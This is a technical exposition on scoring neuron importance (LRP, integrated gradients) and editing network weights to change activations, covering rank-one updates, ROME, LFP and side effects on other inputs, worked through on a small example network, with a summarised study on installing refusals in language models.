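A faster way to score a neuron's importance to the output is to multiply its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This estimates how much the output would fall if the activation were set to zero. In a ReLU network without biases, the score equals the neuron's LRP-0 relevance, as it does for inputs. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero, which is often false. In the small network, h2 has a relevance of 3, but setting it to zero lowers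 y by only 2 because n2 switches off before h2 reaches zero.

Integrated gradients deal with this by following the network along a path. The user picks a baseline input, such as a black picture, and moves in small steps from it to the real one. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extended the method from pixels to hidden neurons under the name conductance. With t running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, a neuron with activation a scores

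∫ (∂y/∂a) · (da/dt) dt.

At each step, this method multiplies the change in the neuron by the output's sensitivity to it, so changes that don't affect the output add nothing to the neuron's score. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that standard gradient code can compute the score, and named this version Neuron Integrated Gradients. The scores of all neurons in a layer add up to the change in the output between baseline and input. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) used the method to find the important neurons in a transformer that ranks documents for a search query.

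The baseline can account for the region directly. If it is the target input with the region blanked out, each score measures how much the region's content changes the output through that neuron. In the small network this baseline is (2, 0), and y rises from 2.25 to 3 as x2 returns to its original value. Neuron n1 scores −0.25 and n2 scores 1, which sum to the 0.75 rise in y. The score for n2 is lower than LRP's 2.5 because n2 stays off until x2 reaches 0.6, and the method counts only the actual rise.

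One layer down, h1 scores −0.6 and h2 scores 1.35. The effects of h1 on n1 and n2 cancel at the target input. On the part of the path where n2 is off, however, x2 lowers h1, which lowers n1, and nothing offsets that loss. A different baseline would give different scores, and an input with a region blanked out may be unlike any in the training data. The path also requires one backward pass per step, whereas LRP needs only one in total.

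### Whether changing the neuron moves the output

Relevance measures how much a neuron contributes to the output, not how sensitive the output is to it, so a highly relevant neuron may have little effect when its activation changes slightly. For example, two neurons might feed the output directly, one with an activation of 4 and an output weight of 0.5, the other with an activation of 0.1 and an output weight of 5. Their relevances are 2 and 0.5, but raising the first neuron's activation by 0.1 raises the output by 0.05, while raising the second's by the same amount raises it by 0.5. An engineer should look at a neuron's relevance when removing its influence, and at the gradient of the output with respect to its activation when nudging it up or down.

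In the small network, the measures rank the four hidden neurons differently:

| Neuron | Relevance of x2 passing through it | Relevance for y | Change in y if set to 0 | Change in y if raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 2.25 | 3 | −2 | +0.15 |
| n1 | −0.25 | 2 | −2 | +0.1 |
| n2 | 2.5 | 1 | −1 | +0.1 |

n1 is the wrong choice if the engineer wants to change how the network responds to what the region contains. It would work as well as n2 if the only aim were to raise y on this one input.

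The last column holds only for small changes. For example, raising h1 to 3 switches n2 off and raises y to 4. It also holds only if the neuron changes alone, but editing the weights of h1 or h2 to raise n2 would change n1 as well.

### An audit of selectors in language models

Testing whether a selector works requires changing the neurons it picks. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) did this for seven selectors in language models in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. Like the page-61 procedure, their study uses LRP scores and makes lasting changes to weights. However, it has no relevance region, scores neurons on many inputs, and sets the weights of thousands of neurons to zero instead of taking a gradient step on one.

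The selectors choose rows of a weight matrix. Each row holds all the weights that produce one output value of a layer, so zeroing the row and its bias sets that value to zero. Three of the selectors are attribution methods: LRP in its transformer version, integrated gradients with 16 steps, and a consensus that averages the two rankings. The others are random choice, average weight size, average activation, and Wanda, which multiplies weight sizes by typical input sizes.

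The first test zeroed the 30% of rows that each selector ranked least important in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity rose from about 11 to 830 with LRP, 98 with integrated gradients and 66 with the consensus. The other four selectors pushed it above 130,000. LRP did far better than the simple baselines, but it still left the model badly damaged, with average accuracy on eight standard tasks no better than when random rows were zeroed.

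A control in the paper's appendix is less favourable to LRP. Eswar and colleagues drew as many rows at random from each layer as LRP had picked there. Perplexity rose to 459, less than with LRP's own rows. The same happened in Qwen3-8B, where perplexity rose to 649 with random rows and 724 with LRP's. In this test, LRP's advantage over the baselines came from its choice of layers, not its choice of rows within them. Integrated gradients did much better than their own control in LLaMA-3.1-8B, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301.

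The top-ranked rows matter more for an edit, and LRP did well at identifying them. Zeroing the 5% of rows it ranked highest in LLaMA-3.2-3B raised perplexity from 13 to about 259,000, while zeroing a random 5% raised it to 882.

The page-61 procedure works from one input, so the stability of a ranking across inputs also matters. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues used LRP to rank rows from 8 text samples and again from 128, then compared the lowest 30% of each ranking. Of all the rows in either set, 63% were in both. With average activation, 93% were in both, but selecting rows that way ruined the model, so a stable ranking may still be wrong.

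### Installing refusals with the selected rows

In the second test, Eswar and colleagues tried to make chat models refuse more harmful requests. They scored each row by its relevance to the difference between the output scores for words that open a refusal ("Unfortunately") and words that open a compliant answer ("Sure"). They ranked rows higher for pushing towards compliance more on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones, and lower for mattering to ordinary text, then zeroed the top-ranked rows. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, about 78% of the rows in LRP's top 1% were input weights of feed-forward neurons, the kind of weights that an activation edit would change.

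The table shows both tests on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The perplexities are for the base model, and the refusal rates are for the chat version, with rows chosen to make it refuse hateful requests.

| Selector | Perplexity without the "least important" 30% | Hateful requests refused | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 11 | 49% | 30% |
| Random | 762,286 | 38% | 46% |
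| Average activation | 139,874 | 12% | 19% |
| LRP | 830 | 82% | 78% |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 84% | 81% |
| Consensus | 66 | 85% | 83% |

The edit changed the refusal rate in the intended direction with all three attribution methods. Choosing rows by average activation instead made the model refuse less, which fits the warning from Achtibat and colleagues that strong activation does not prove usefulness. The choice of individual rows also mattered in this model. Editing the same number of random rows in the same layers gave a refusal rate of 27%, against 81% for LRP's rows in the same run. Eswar and colleagues ran this control only for LRP and only in this model, with three random draws.

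The LRP edit had large side effects. Refusals rose from 30% to 78% on a set of 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 51% to 29%. Fluency was nearly intact, with a perplexity of 13, and the model refused only 0.4% of the matched harmless requests. To make the model refuse medical and legal topics, the LRP edit had to zero about 10% of all rows, after which the model solved none of the mathematics problems. The refusal rates also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because each is the best result from 36 combinations of settings.

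This test is some evidence that the sign of an LRP score can predict the direction of an edit's effect. The rows had negative relevance for refusal, and zeroing them raised refusal. But the LRP edit zeroed about 27,500 rows at once, so many of their scores could have had the wrong sign without being noticed. Relevance also estimates the effect of zeroing better than the effects of other changes. The effect of a small gradient step on one neuron depends on the output's sensitivity to that neuron, which the audit didn't measure.

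LRP and integrated gradients installed refusals through almost entirely different rows. Only 3 to 6% of the rows in either method's top 1% were in both. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons in the two smallest models, and the two methods were about even in the larger ones. Eswar and colleagues concluded that many different sets of rows are sufficient and that none is the unique mechanism of refusal. Several candidate neurons may therefore work equally well, and a successful edit doesn't show that the network had relied on the chosen neuron alone.

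## The gradient step on the upstream weights

Once an engineer has chosen a neuron, a program can compute the edit with one forward pass and one backward pass on the target input. The backward pass starts from the chosen neuron instead of the network's output, and it gives the rate at which the neuron's activation a changes with each upstream weight w. The program then changes all of these weights at once:

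w_new = w_old ± η · ∂a/∂w,

where η is the step size, with a plus sign to raise the activation and a minus sign to lower it.

### What a small step achieves

For small changes to the weights, the activation changes by roughly the sum of each weight's change times its derivative. Putting the update into that sum gives

Δa ≈ Σ (∂a/∂w) · Δw = ± η · Σ (∂a/∂w)² = ± η · ‖∇a‖².

The last factor is the squared length of the gradient, the sum of the squares of its entries. It is positive unless the whole gradient is zero, so a small enough step moves the activation in the intended direction. No other weight change of the same overall size has a larger first-order effect. The step size alone is a poor guide to how far the activation will move. If one neuron's gradient is ten times as long as another's, the same η moves its activation a hundred times as far.

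### Why each layer's gradient has rank one

Let W be a layer's weight matrix, with one row per neuron, and let u be the vector of values entering the layer. The neurons' sums before the activation function are z = Wu + b. The weight Wⱼₖ affects a only through the sum zⱼ, and zⱼ changes with that weight at the rate uₖ. By the chain rule,

∂a/∂Wⱼₖ = δⱼ · uₖ, with δⱼ = ∂a/∂zⱼ,

or, for the whole matrix, ∂a/∂W = δuᵀ. This is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Every row is a multiple of the layer's input, and δⱼ determines how large a multiple neuron j receives. The backward pass computes δ layer by layer: a neuron's δ is the slope of its activation function times the weighted sum of the δs of the neurons it feeds.

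*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin et al., 2021) edits language models using the fact that the gradient of a loss with respect to a layer's weights has rank one. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that this is true for any function of the layer's output, so it also applies to a neuron's activation. But it requires a single input vector per layer. Transformers and convolutional layers reuse their weights, so their gradients are sums of rank-one matrices, one for each token or position.

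The rank-one form saves memory. A 10,000 × 10,000 matrix has 100 million entries, but δ and u together have only 20,000. A program that stores the two vectors and the step size can later undo the step, apart from rounding errors, without a full copy of the old weights.

### Raising n2 in the small network

In the small network used above, the input x = (2, 1) gives h1 = 1, h2 = 2 and n2 = 1. Suppose an engineer wants to raise n2 with a step size of 0.05. Six weights are upstream of n2, two on its own inputs and two each on the inputs of h1 and h2.

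The gradient for n2's own weights equals the values that reach it, (1, 2). Since n2 falls by 1 when h1 rises by 1, the gradient for h1's weights is −1 times the input, or (−2, −1). The gradient for h2's weights is the input itself, (2, 1), because n2 rises by 1 when h2 rises by 1.

| Weight | Before | Gradient of n2 | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 1 | −2 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| x2 to h1 | −1 | −1 | −0.05 | −1.05 |
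| x1 to h2 | 0.25 | 2 | +0.1 | 0.35 |
| x2 to h2 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.05 | 1.55 |
| h1 to n2 | −1 | 1 | +0.05 | −0.95 |
| h2 to n2 | 1 | 2 | +0.1 | 1.1 |

The squared length of the gradient is 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 15, so the predicted rise is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. With the new weights, h1 is 0.75, h2 is 2.25, and n2 is −0.95 × 0.75 + 1.1 × 2.25 = 1.7625. The actual rise of 0.7625 is slightly larger than predicted because the values reaching n2 and the weights on them changed together. The edit also affects n1 and y, which the next section covers.

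Both weights from x1 changed by 0.1 and both weights from x2 by 0.05, although LRP-0 gives x2 three times the relevance of x1. This is because the step for each weight scales with its input, and x1 is twice as large as x2. An engineer who picks n2 because x2 is the most relevant input to it will therefore mostly change how the lower layer responds to x1.

### Three objectives

The inventors stated their aim in terms of the network output or its square, but suggested the gradient of the neuron's output. In the small network, these objectives give the following gradients for the weights upstream of n2:

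| Weights on the inputs of | Gradient of n2 | Gradient of y | Gradient of y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| h2 | (2, 1) | (3, 1.5) | (18, 9) |
| n2 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (6, 12) |
| Squared length | 15 | 16.25 | 585 |

The gradient of y with respect to h1's weights is zero because h1's effects through n1 and n2 cancel. An edit aimed at y therefore doesn't change h1, while an edit aimed at n2 weakens it. Both paths from h2 raise y, so h2's weights change more than when n2 is the objective. With a step size of 0.05, the edit aimed at y raises y from 3 to 3.85 and n2 to 1.6625, slightly less than n2 reaches with the edit aimed at n2.

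The gradient of y² is 2y times the gradient of y. At y = 3, the gradient of y² points in the same direction but is six times as long, so a step size that suits y may be far too large for y². A step of 0.05 on y² raises the output from 3 to about 9.2.

Squaring the output reverses the direction of the gradient step only when the output is negative. In the variant y = n1 − n2, the input (2, 1) gives an output of 1, so the factor 2y is positive and raising the square lowers n2. The input (0, 1) gives an output of −0.75, so the factor is negative and raising the square raises n2. The gradient is zero when the output is zero and small when the output is near zero, so an edit meant to make uncertain answers more definite has the least effect on the most uncertain ones.

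### Neurons that are off

A ReLU neuron with a negative sum still outputs zero after any small change to its weights, so the gradient of its activation with respect to every upstream weight is zero. On the input (2, 0), n2 receives −2 from h1 and 0.5 from h2, a sum of −1.5. All six entries of the gradient are therefore zero, and the update changes no weights at any step size.

Researchers usually discuss this problem in the context of training, where a neuron counts as dead if it is off for all training inputs. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) adds that a dead neuron also blocks the gradient that would pass through it to the neurons feeding it. An activation edit fails whenever the chosen neuron is off on the target input, even if it is on for other inputs.

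The patent's connection test does not exclude such neurons, but choosing by relevance does, because a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing and so has no relevance. This also excludes some neurons that an engineer may want to strengthen, such as a hull detector that just fails to respond to an unusual boat.

Following the gradient of the neuron's sum instead of its output is a simple way around the problem. On the input (2, 0), the squared length of that gradient is 12.25, and a step of 0.15 raises the sum from −1.5 to about 0.2, which switches n2 on. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) describes a related method for training. The method leaves the forward pass unchanged but uses the slope of a smooth function in the backward pass, so inactive neurons still receive updates. In a test on a ten-layer network prone to inactivity, it increased activity in all layers, whereas activity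 fell or stagnated with standard ReLU.

Other remedies from training are less suitable for an edit. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) resets a neuron's incoming weights to random values and its outgoing weights to zero, which erases whatever the neuron had learned. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses a penalty that pushes the rows of each weight matrix towards orthogonality. When the active neurons' weights change, the penalty also changes the weights of inactive neurons, which may reactivate some of those neurons. This effect is indirect and not guaranteed, so an engineer could not use it to raise one particular neuron's output.

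Lowering an activation can create the same problem. For the input (2, 1), a downward step of 0.05 takes n2 from 1 to 0.2625, but a step of 0.1 makes its sum −0.45 and turns the neuron off. After that, further steps along the gradient of the output have no effect, whether downward or upward. To turn the neuron on again, the engineer would need to restore the stored weights or use the gradient of the sum.

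### Steps that are too large

The prediction η · ‖∇a‖² assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the step. In the small network the exact result of an upward step on n2 is

n2 = 1 + 15η + 5η²,

as long as h1 stays active. The term 15η is the prediction and 5η² is the error. At η = 0.2, h1 reaches zero and the formula changes. A step of 0.5 takes n2 to 9, compared with a prediction of 8.5, and a step of 1 takes it to 21, compared with 16.

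The prediction error tends to be worse in deeper networks. In a plain ReLU network where the edit changes the weights of L layers, the activation is a polynomial of degree up to L in the step size η until some neuron switches on or off. The prediction includes only the first power of η. With ten edited layers, it may omit nine higher powers, and the polynomial changes each time a neuron switches.

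Taking many small steps avoids most of this error if the program recomputes the gradient each time. The process does not stop by itself. After the first step of 0.05, the squared length of n2's gradient has grown from 15 to about 16.2, so a second step of the same size raises n2 by 0.83, more than the first did.

### The same network with a larger activation

Weight edits can also raise a neuron's activation without changing the network's output. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c multiplies its activation by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c then cancels the effect on everything downstream. For example, doubling n2's incoming weights to −2 and 2 and halving its outgoing weight to 0.5 raises n2 from 1 to 2 on the target input, while y stays the same on every input.

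The page-61 edit can't make this exchange around the chosen neuron because it doesn't change that neuron's outgoing weights. But a method that can also change those weights could raise the activation without changing any prediction, so a higher activation alone is not evidence that the network behaves differently.

The symmetry also makes the effect of a given step size somewhat arbitrary. In the rescaled network, the gradient for n2's own weights is still (1, 2), but the gradients for the weights of h1 and h2 are twice as large, so the full gradient's squared length is 45 instead of 15. A step of 0.05 raises n2's contribution to y from 1 to about 2.14, compared with 1.76 in the original network, even though the two networks gave identical outputs before the edit.

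Relevance does not have this weakness. LRP-0 gives n2 a relevance of 1 in both networks because the larger activation and the smaller outgoing weight cancel. A target is also safer if the engineer states it relative to the current activation, because doubling n2 changes its contribution by the same amount in both networks, whereas raising it by 1 does not.

### Stepping to a target

Choosing a target value a* in advance gives the procedure the stopping rule it lacks. The prediction can then supply the step size:

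η = (a* − a) / ‖∇a‖².

The program takes the step, measures the activation again, and repeats until the activation is close enough to the target. For a target of 2, the formula gives a step of 1/15, which raises n2 from 1 to 2.022. A second, very small step in the other direction corrects most of the excess. If the neuron is off, the program has to use the neuron's sum instead of its activation.

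If only the weights on the chosen neuron's own inputs change, upstream neurons keep their old activations and the neuron's sum is linear in those weights, so the prediction is exact as long as the neuron stays on. The squared gradient length for n2's own weights is 1 + 4 = 5, and a step of 1/5 changes them from −1 and 1 to −0.8 and 1.4. This gives n2 the intended output, −0.8 × 1 + 1.4 × 2 = 2.

This is also the smallest change to these weights that reaches the target. If u is the vector of values entering the neuron, z its current sum and z* the desired sum, the smallest change is

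Δw = (z* − z) · u / ‖u‖².

Any other solution adds a component at right angles to u, which makes the change larger without affecting the sum. The formula needs no iteration. It also works on inactive neurons because it uses the sum.

An engineer can also search for the change numerically. *Edit at your own risk* (2023) describes direct low-rank editing, which adds the product of two thin matrices to one layer's weights and optimises only those two matrices. The user caps the rank, and a cap of one forces the same column-times-row form as a single gradient step. This method is more flexible than the formula because it can optimise an objective for the network's output over many examples.

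### ROME: find the activation first, then write it

The methods so far require the engineer to know how far to move the neuron. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which works this out from the desired output. Like the page-61 edit, ROME uses gradients to change an activation and makes a lasting weight change computed around one fact or input. But it has no relevance map, and it sets a whole vector of values instead of one neuron's output.

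Meng and colleagues wanted to change single facts in a language model, such as making it place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. They edited one feed-forward block in the middle of the network. The block's first weight matrix produces the activations of its neurons, and its second, W, combines them into the block's output. Their method, ROME, treats W as a memory that maps keys (the activations entering it) to values (its outputs).

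It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on texts that end with the subject, here "Space Needle", and record the vector that enters W at the subject's last token. The average over texts with different random openings is the key k*.
2. Find an output v* that makes the model give the new answer. The program substitutes a trial vector for the block's output at that token and improves it by gradient descent, without touching any weights. The loss rewards the new answer and penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", to keep the subject's general character. The search stops once the loss reaches 0.05, or after 20 steps.
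3. Change W so that it maps k* to v*.

The last step extends the smallest-change formula to a whole matrix and takes other inputs into account. Let K be a matrix of existing keys and V their values, and assume that W already fits them with the least squared error. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that fits them as well as possible while satisfying Ŵk* = v* exactly. With C = KKᵀ, setting the derivative of this constrained problem to zero gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column vector. Multiplying by the inverse of C and using the constraint to find Λ gives

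Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The change is again a column vector times a row vector. If C is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is the smallest possible change. Otherwise, C⁻¹ shifts the change towards directions that rarely occur in other keys. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors computed on Wikipedia text.

Suppose that on a sample of other inputs, h1 has a mean square of 1 and h2 of 4, and the two are never active together. The smallest weight change that takes n2 from 1 to 2 adds 0.2 to the weight from h1 and 0.4 to the weight from h2. The formula with C adds 0.5 and 0.25 instead. This is a larger change overall, but it lowers the mean squared disturbance of n2's sum on the sample from 0.68 to 0.5, because it changes the weight from h2 less, and h2 is usually the stronger signal.

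An engineer could use the same two-stage approach for a single neuron. To raise y from 3 to 3.5 through n2 alone, the engineer would search over activations to find that n2 has to be 1.5, then use the smallest-change formula to set its incoming weights to −0.9 and 1.2. Choosing the target by its effect on the output removes the mismatch between aim and method in the patent passage. Meng and colleagues note that earlier work on convolutional networks solved the writing step by numerical optimisation instead of a formula.

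For comparison, Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned the second matrix of a single block by ordinary gradient steps, stopping when the loss fell to 0.03. This is closer to the page-61 edit because each gradient step changes the weights, but the steps still reduce a loss on the model's answer.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language-model architecture without attention layers. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests ROME on moral judgements and edits a software library's default layer without first locating the relevant one. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the rank-one form of a ROME edit can help an investigator identify the edited layer.

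### Letting relevance determine the step

The page-61 procedure uses relevance only to choose the neuron. In *Efficient and Flexible Neural Network Training through Layer-wise Feedback Propagation*, Weber, Berend and colleagues (2023) instead computed weight changes from relevance-like scores. Their method, LFP, trains whole networks and does not use a relevance region or a chosen neuron. Three of the paper's seven authors, Binder, Samek and Lapuschkin, are also inventors on the patent.

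LFP starts with a reward for each output neuron, which is positive if the output helps with the task and negative if it hurts. The program passes the rewards back through the network with LRP's rules, so that every neuron j receives a reward rⱼ. Each weight then changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = η · |wᵢⱼ| · xᵢ / zⱼ · rⱼ.

Weber and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, with the basic LRP-0 rule and a suitable reward, this update equals gradient descent with each weight's step multiplied by the weight's absolute value. In practice they add a small constant to the denominator, as in LRP-ε, which can change an update's size and even its sign.

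In the small network, using y as the reward makes each neuron's reward equal to its LRP-0 relevance. Neuron h1 has a reward of zero, so its weights stay the same, as they do under the gradient of y.

LFP can also start from a single neuron. If n2 receives its own activation as a reward, the changes to its own weights and to h1's weights match the gradient step, because all of those weights have an absolute value of 1. The two methods differ only at h2. With a step size of 0.05, the gradient step adds 0.1 to h2's weight from x1 and 0.05 to its weight from x2, while LFP adds 0.025 and 0.075. LFP raises n2 to 1.625, slightly less than the 1.7625 from the gradient step, but most of its change at h2 goes to the connection from x2, the input that the relevance map marks. In this example, LFP comes closer to what an engineer would want from an edit guided by such a map.

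Because the rule multiplies by the weight's size, a connection with a weight of zero never changes, and the rule can only adjust connections that the network already uses. LFP also leaves neurons that did not contribute to the output unchanged, so it cannot make an inactive neuron active. Its main advantage over the gradient is that it works with neurons whose activation function is a step, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the page-61 update would do nothing. In their first tests, on three small artificial datasets, Weber and colleagues found that LFP reached the same accuracy as gradient descent with a learning rate about a hundredth as large. An engineer who switches from one rule to the other therefore has to choose a new step size.

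## How the edit affects other inputs, neurons and the output

The weights that an activation edit changes also process every other input, so the chosen neuron's activation changes on those inputs as well. Write g(x) for the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to all its upstream weights, computed on the input x. An upward edit on the target input x adds η · g(x) to the weights. On another input x′, the first-order approximation of the previous section gives:

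Δa(x′) ≈ η · g(x) · g(x′).

The expression g(x) · g(x′) is a dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For x′ = x it becomes the squared length ‖g(x)‖², which gives the intended effect. The share of the intended change that carries over to x′ is therefore

k(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′) / ‖g(x)‖².

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) derives this ratio for a network's output and uses it to measure how similar the network treats two inputs as being. The algebra is the same for a hidden neuron. At a ratio of 0, the neuron's activation on x′ does not change, and at a negative ratio it moves in the opposite direction.

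### A second input for the small network

On the input x′ = (1, 2), the small network has h1 = 0, h2 = 3.25, n1 = 1.625 and n2 = 3.25, so y = 4.875. The edit of the previous section raised n2 on x = (2, 1) with a step size of 0.05. Its effect on x′ depends on these gradients of n2:

| Weights on the inputs of | Gradient on x | Gradient on x′ | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
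| h2 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| n2 | (1, 2) | (0, 3.25) | 6.5 |
| All six weights | | | 10.5 |

The predicted rise on x′ is 0.05 × 10.5 = 0.525, or 70% of the 0.75 predicted on x. With the new weights, h2 is 3.45 and n2 is 1.1 × 3.45 = 3.795. The actual rise of 0.545 is 71% of the actual rise on x.

Each layer's gradient has rank one, which shows where the carry-over comes from. If a layer's gradient is δuᵀ on x and δ′u′ᵀ on x′, the layer adds (δ · δ′)(u · u′) to the dot product. A layer therefore contributes a lot when it receives similar values on x and x′ and its neurons affect the chosen neuron in similar ways on both. Neuron h1 contributes nothing here because it is off on x′.

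For the chosen neuron's own weights, the first factor is 1 if the neuron is on for both inputs. If its inputs come from ReLU neurons, u · u′ is never negative, so an upward edit to these weights cannot lower the neuron's sum on any input. But the edit can raise the sum more on another input than on the target. For example, the smallest change to n2's own weights that raises it by 1 on x, from 1 to 2, raises it by 1.3 on x′, from 3.25 to 4.55.

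The formula wrongly predicts no change on inputs where the edit switches the neuron on. On (2, 0.5), n2 has a sum of −0.25 before the edit, so its gradient is zero, but after the edit n2 is about 0.41. An engineer using dot products to look for side effects should therefore take the gradient of the sum on inputs where the neuron is off, which here predicts a new sum of 0.4.

### How far one update carries in trained networks

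The function g(x) · g(x′) of the two inputs is called the neural tangent kernel. Theorists study it mainly in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where it stays constant during training. In a network of ordinary size, every step changes it a little, so predictions based on its initial value become unreliable over many steps.

Most measurements of carry-over come from ordinary training, where the steps reduce a loss and may change every weight. Like the formula above, they compare two inputs through the weight gradient. *Stiffness* (2019) shows that a small step on one example changes the loss on another by minus the step size times the dot product of their loss gradients. It uses the sign of this dot product, which shows whether the two examples help or hurt each other, and the cosine, which also shows how closely their gradients align. For n2 on x and x′, the cosine is 0.69.

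*The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) calls a classifier locally elastic if an update on one input changes the prediction a lot for similar inputs and little for dissimilar ones. For example, training on an Egyptian cat should change the prediction for a Persian cat, while training on a German shepherd should barely change the prediction for a trailer truck. Linear classifiers lack this property because their gradient is the input itself, so the dot product can be large even for two inputs that are far apart. In a ReLU network, neurons that are inactive for either input add nothing to the sum, as happened with h1.

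*Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) reports that extensive experiments found local elasticity in well-trained networks, meaning that an update on one input changes the output more for related inputs than for unrelated ones. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) found that this pattern appears long before a classifier reaches its final accuracy. An edit to a trained classifier should therefore affect related inputs more, but only on average, because the network can represent two unrelated objects as similar when, for example, both are photographed on water.

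Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, studied single updates to a classifier of handwritten digits. After one step on a "4", with a large learning rate to make the effect visible, the network assigned a higher probability to "4" for an image of a "9". Its output for an image of a "0" hardly changed. Ren splits this effect into three factors: the gap between the network's answer and the correct one, the kernel, and a term for the current prediction on the second input. During training, the gap shrinks as the answer improves, and the side effects shrink with it. A page-61 edit has no gap factor because it uses no correct answer.

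*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) proposes that carry-over explains some false statements after fine-tuning. For example, a model may answer one question with a phrase or fact from the answer to another. The paper also describes a "squeezing effect" in which training too long with a method that uses preferred and rejected answers makes even the preferred answers less likely. Lowering the probability of one response does not by itself determine which others become more likely, and an engineer who lowers a neuron's output faces the same uncertainty.

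*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tested the idea on edits to single facts. It computed the cosine between the gradient of the edited fact and the gradients of related facts that should change with it. Across several models and editing methods, a higher cosine correlated with the edit carrying over better to the related facts, though the paper did not establish a cause. The cosine was low in typical failure cases, such as negated statements and questions in another language.

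Many weak effects can also add up. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, distinguish "collision", in which a few updates conflict strongly with existing behaviour, from "erosion", in which many updates each push slightly in the same direction. For instance, fine-tuning on worked answers to mathematics problems gradually made models less likely to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. Leaving out the tokens that conflicted most strongly protected general abilities but hardly changed this drift. One activation edit may therefore pass every test while a hundred similar edits do damage, because limiting the size of each conflict does not limit their sum.

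### Other neurons that use the edited weights

The dot-product formula also works for any other neuron and for the output, with g(x′) replaced by that quantity's gradient on x′ and zeros for edited weights that do not affect it. In the small network, n1 and n2 both take input from h1 and h2. The edit on x lowers h1 from 1 to 0.75 and raises h2 from 2 to 2.25. Neuron n1 weights h1 by 1 and h2 by 0.5, so it falls from 2 to 1.875. This drop offsets part of the effect of n2's rise on y, which goes from 3 to 3.6375 instead of the 3.7625 it would reach if n1 stayed at 2.

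On x′, h1 is off and n1 rises with h2. The edit therefore reaches the output there through both neurons:

| Input | Change in n2 | Change in n1 | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target input x = (2, 1) | +0.7625 | −0.125 | +0.6375 |
| x′ = (1, 2) | +0.545 | +0.1 | +0.645 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The edit changes n2 by only 71% as much on x′ as on the target input x, so judged by n2 it looks partly specific to x. But the output rises slightly more on x′ than on x. On (2, 0), n2 is off before and after the edit, yet y falls from 2.25 to 2.15, a change that inspecting only the chosen neuron would miss.

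Changing only n2's own weights would avoid the effect on n1, but it can increase the carry-over to other inputs, as in the rise of 1.3 above. A deeper edit spreads the change over more weights and reaches more neurons. Projections can remove selected dot products before the program applies the step.

### Weights used at every position

Because a convolutional layer reuses its filter weights, the dot product between two pictures compares every position in one with every position in the other:

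Σₚ Σ_q (δₚ · δ′_q)(uₚ · u′_q),

where uₚ is the patch at position p of the first picture and u′_q the patch at position q of the second. A hull at the left of the target image can therefore affect the response to a similar shape at the right of another. Charpiat and colleagues note that high similarity in a convolutional network no longer requires matching first-layer activations at each position. Only their averages over the picture, weighted by their effect on the output, have to match.

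The edit also affects neurons elsewhere in the target image that use the same filter. Suppose a filter has two weights, the chosen neuron receives the patch (1, 2), and another neuron of the same filter receives (2, 4). The smallest filter change that raises the chosen neuron's sum by 1 is (0.2, 0.4). It raises the other neuron's sum by 0.4 + 1.6 = 2, because the second patch is twice the first.

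In a transformer, the feed-forward weights process every token of every text, so an edit computed at one word also affects the others. Even tokens that have little in common as outputs can influence each other. Ren and colleagues approximate the influence between two tokens with two terms. The first requires both tokens to push the scores of the same output words in related directions. The second uses the weights that turn the model's internal vector into word scores, and these weights link different words. They used the influence estimates to match English questions with their translations into four languages. Adding the second term raised accuracy from 0.445 to 0.600 on mathematics problems and from 0.488 to 0.625 on general-knowledge questions. An engineer who checks an edit only on texts that share words with the target could miss such effects.

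### Neurons with several functions

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activations, which is called superposition. As a result, one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An engineer who lowers a neuron's response to water may also lower its response to blue cars.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, edited single feed-forward neurons in twelve-layer language models. Each edit makes a lasting change to one neuron's weights, as an activation edit can, but it uses no relevance region and sets the new weights by formula instead of gradient steps. In the main test, the edit changes only the neuron's outgoing weights, which the page-61 procedure doesn't change. It adds a multiple of a target word's vector to these weights, so that the neuron promotes that word whenever it fires.

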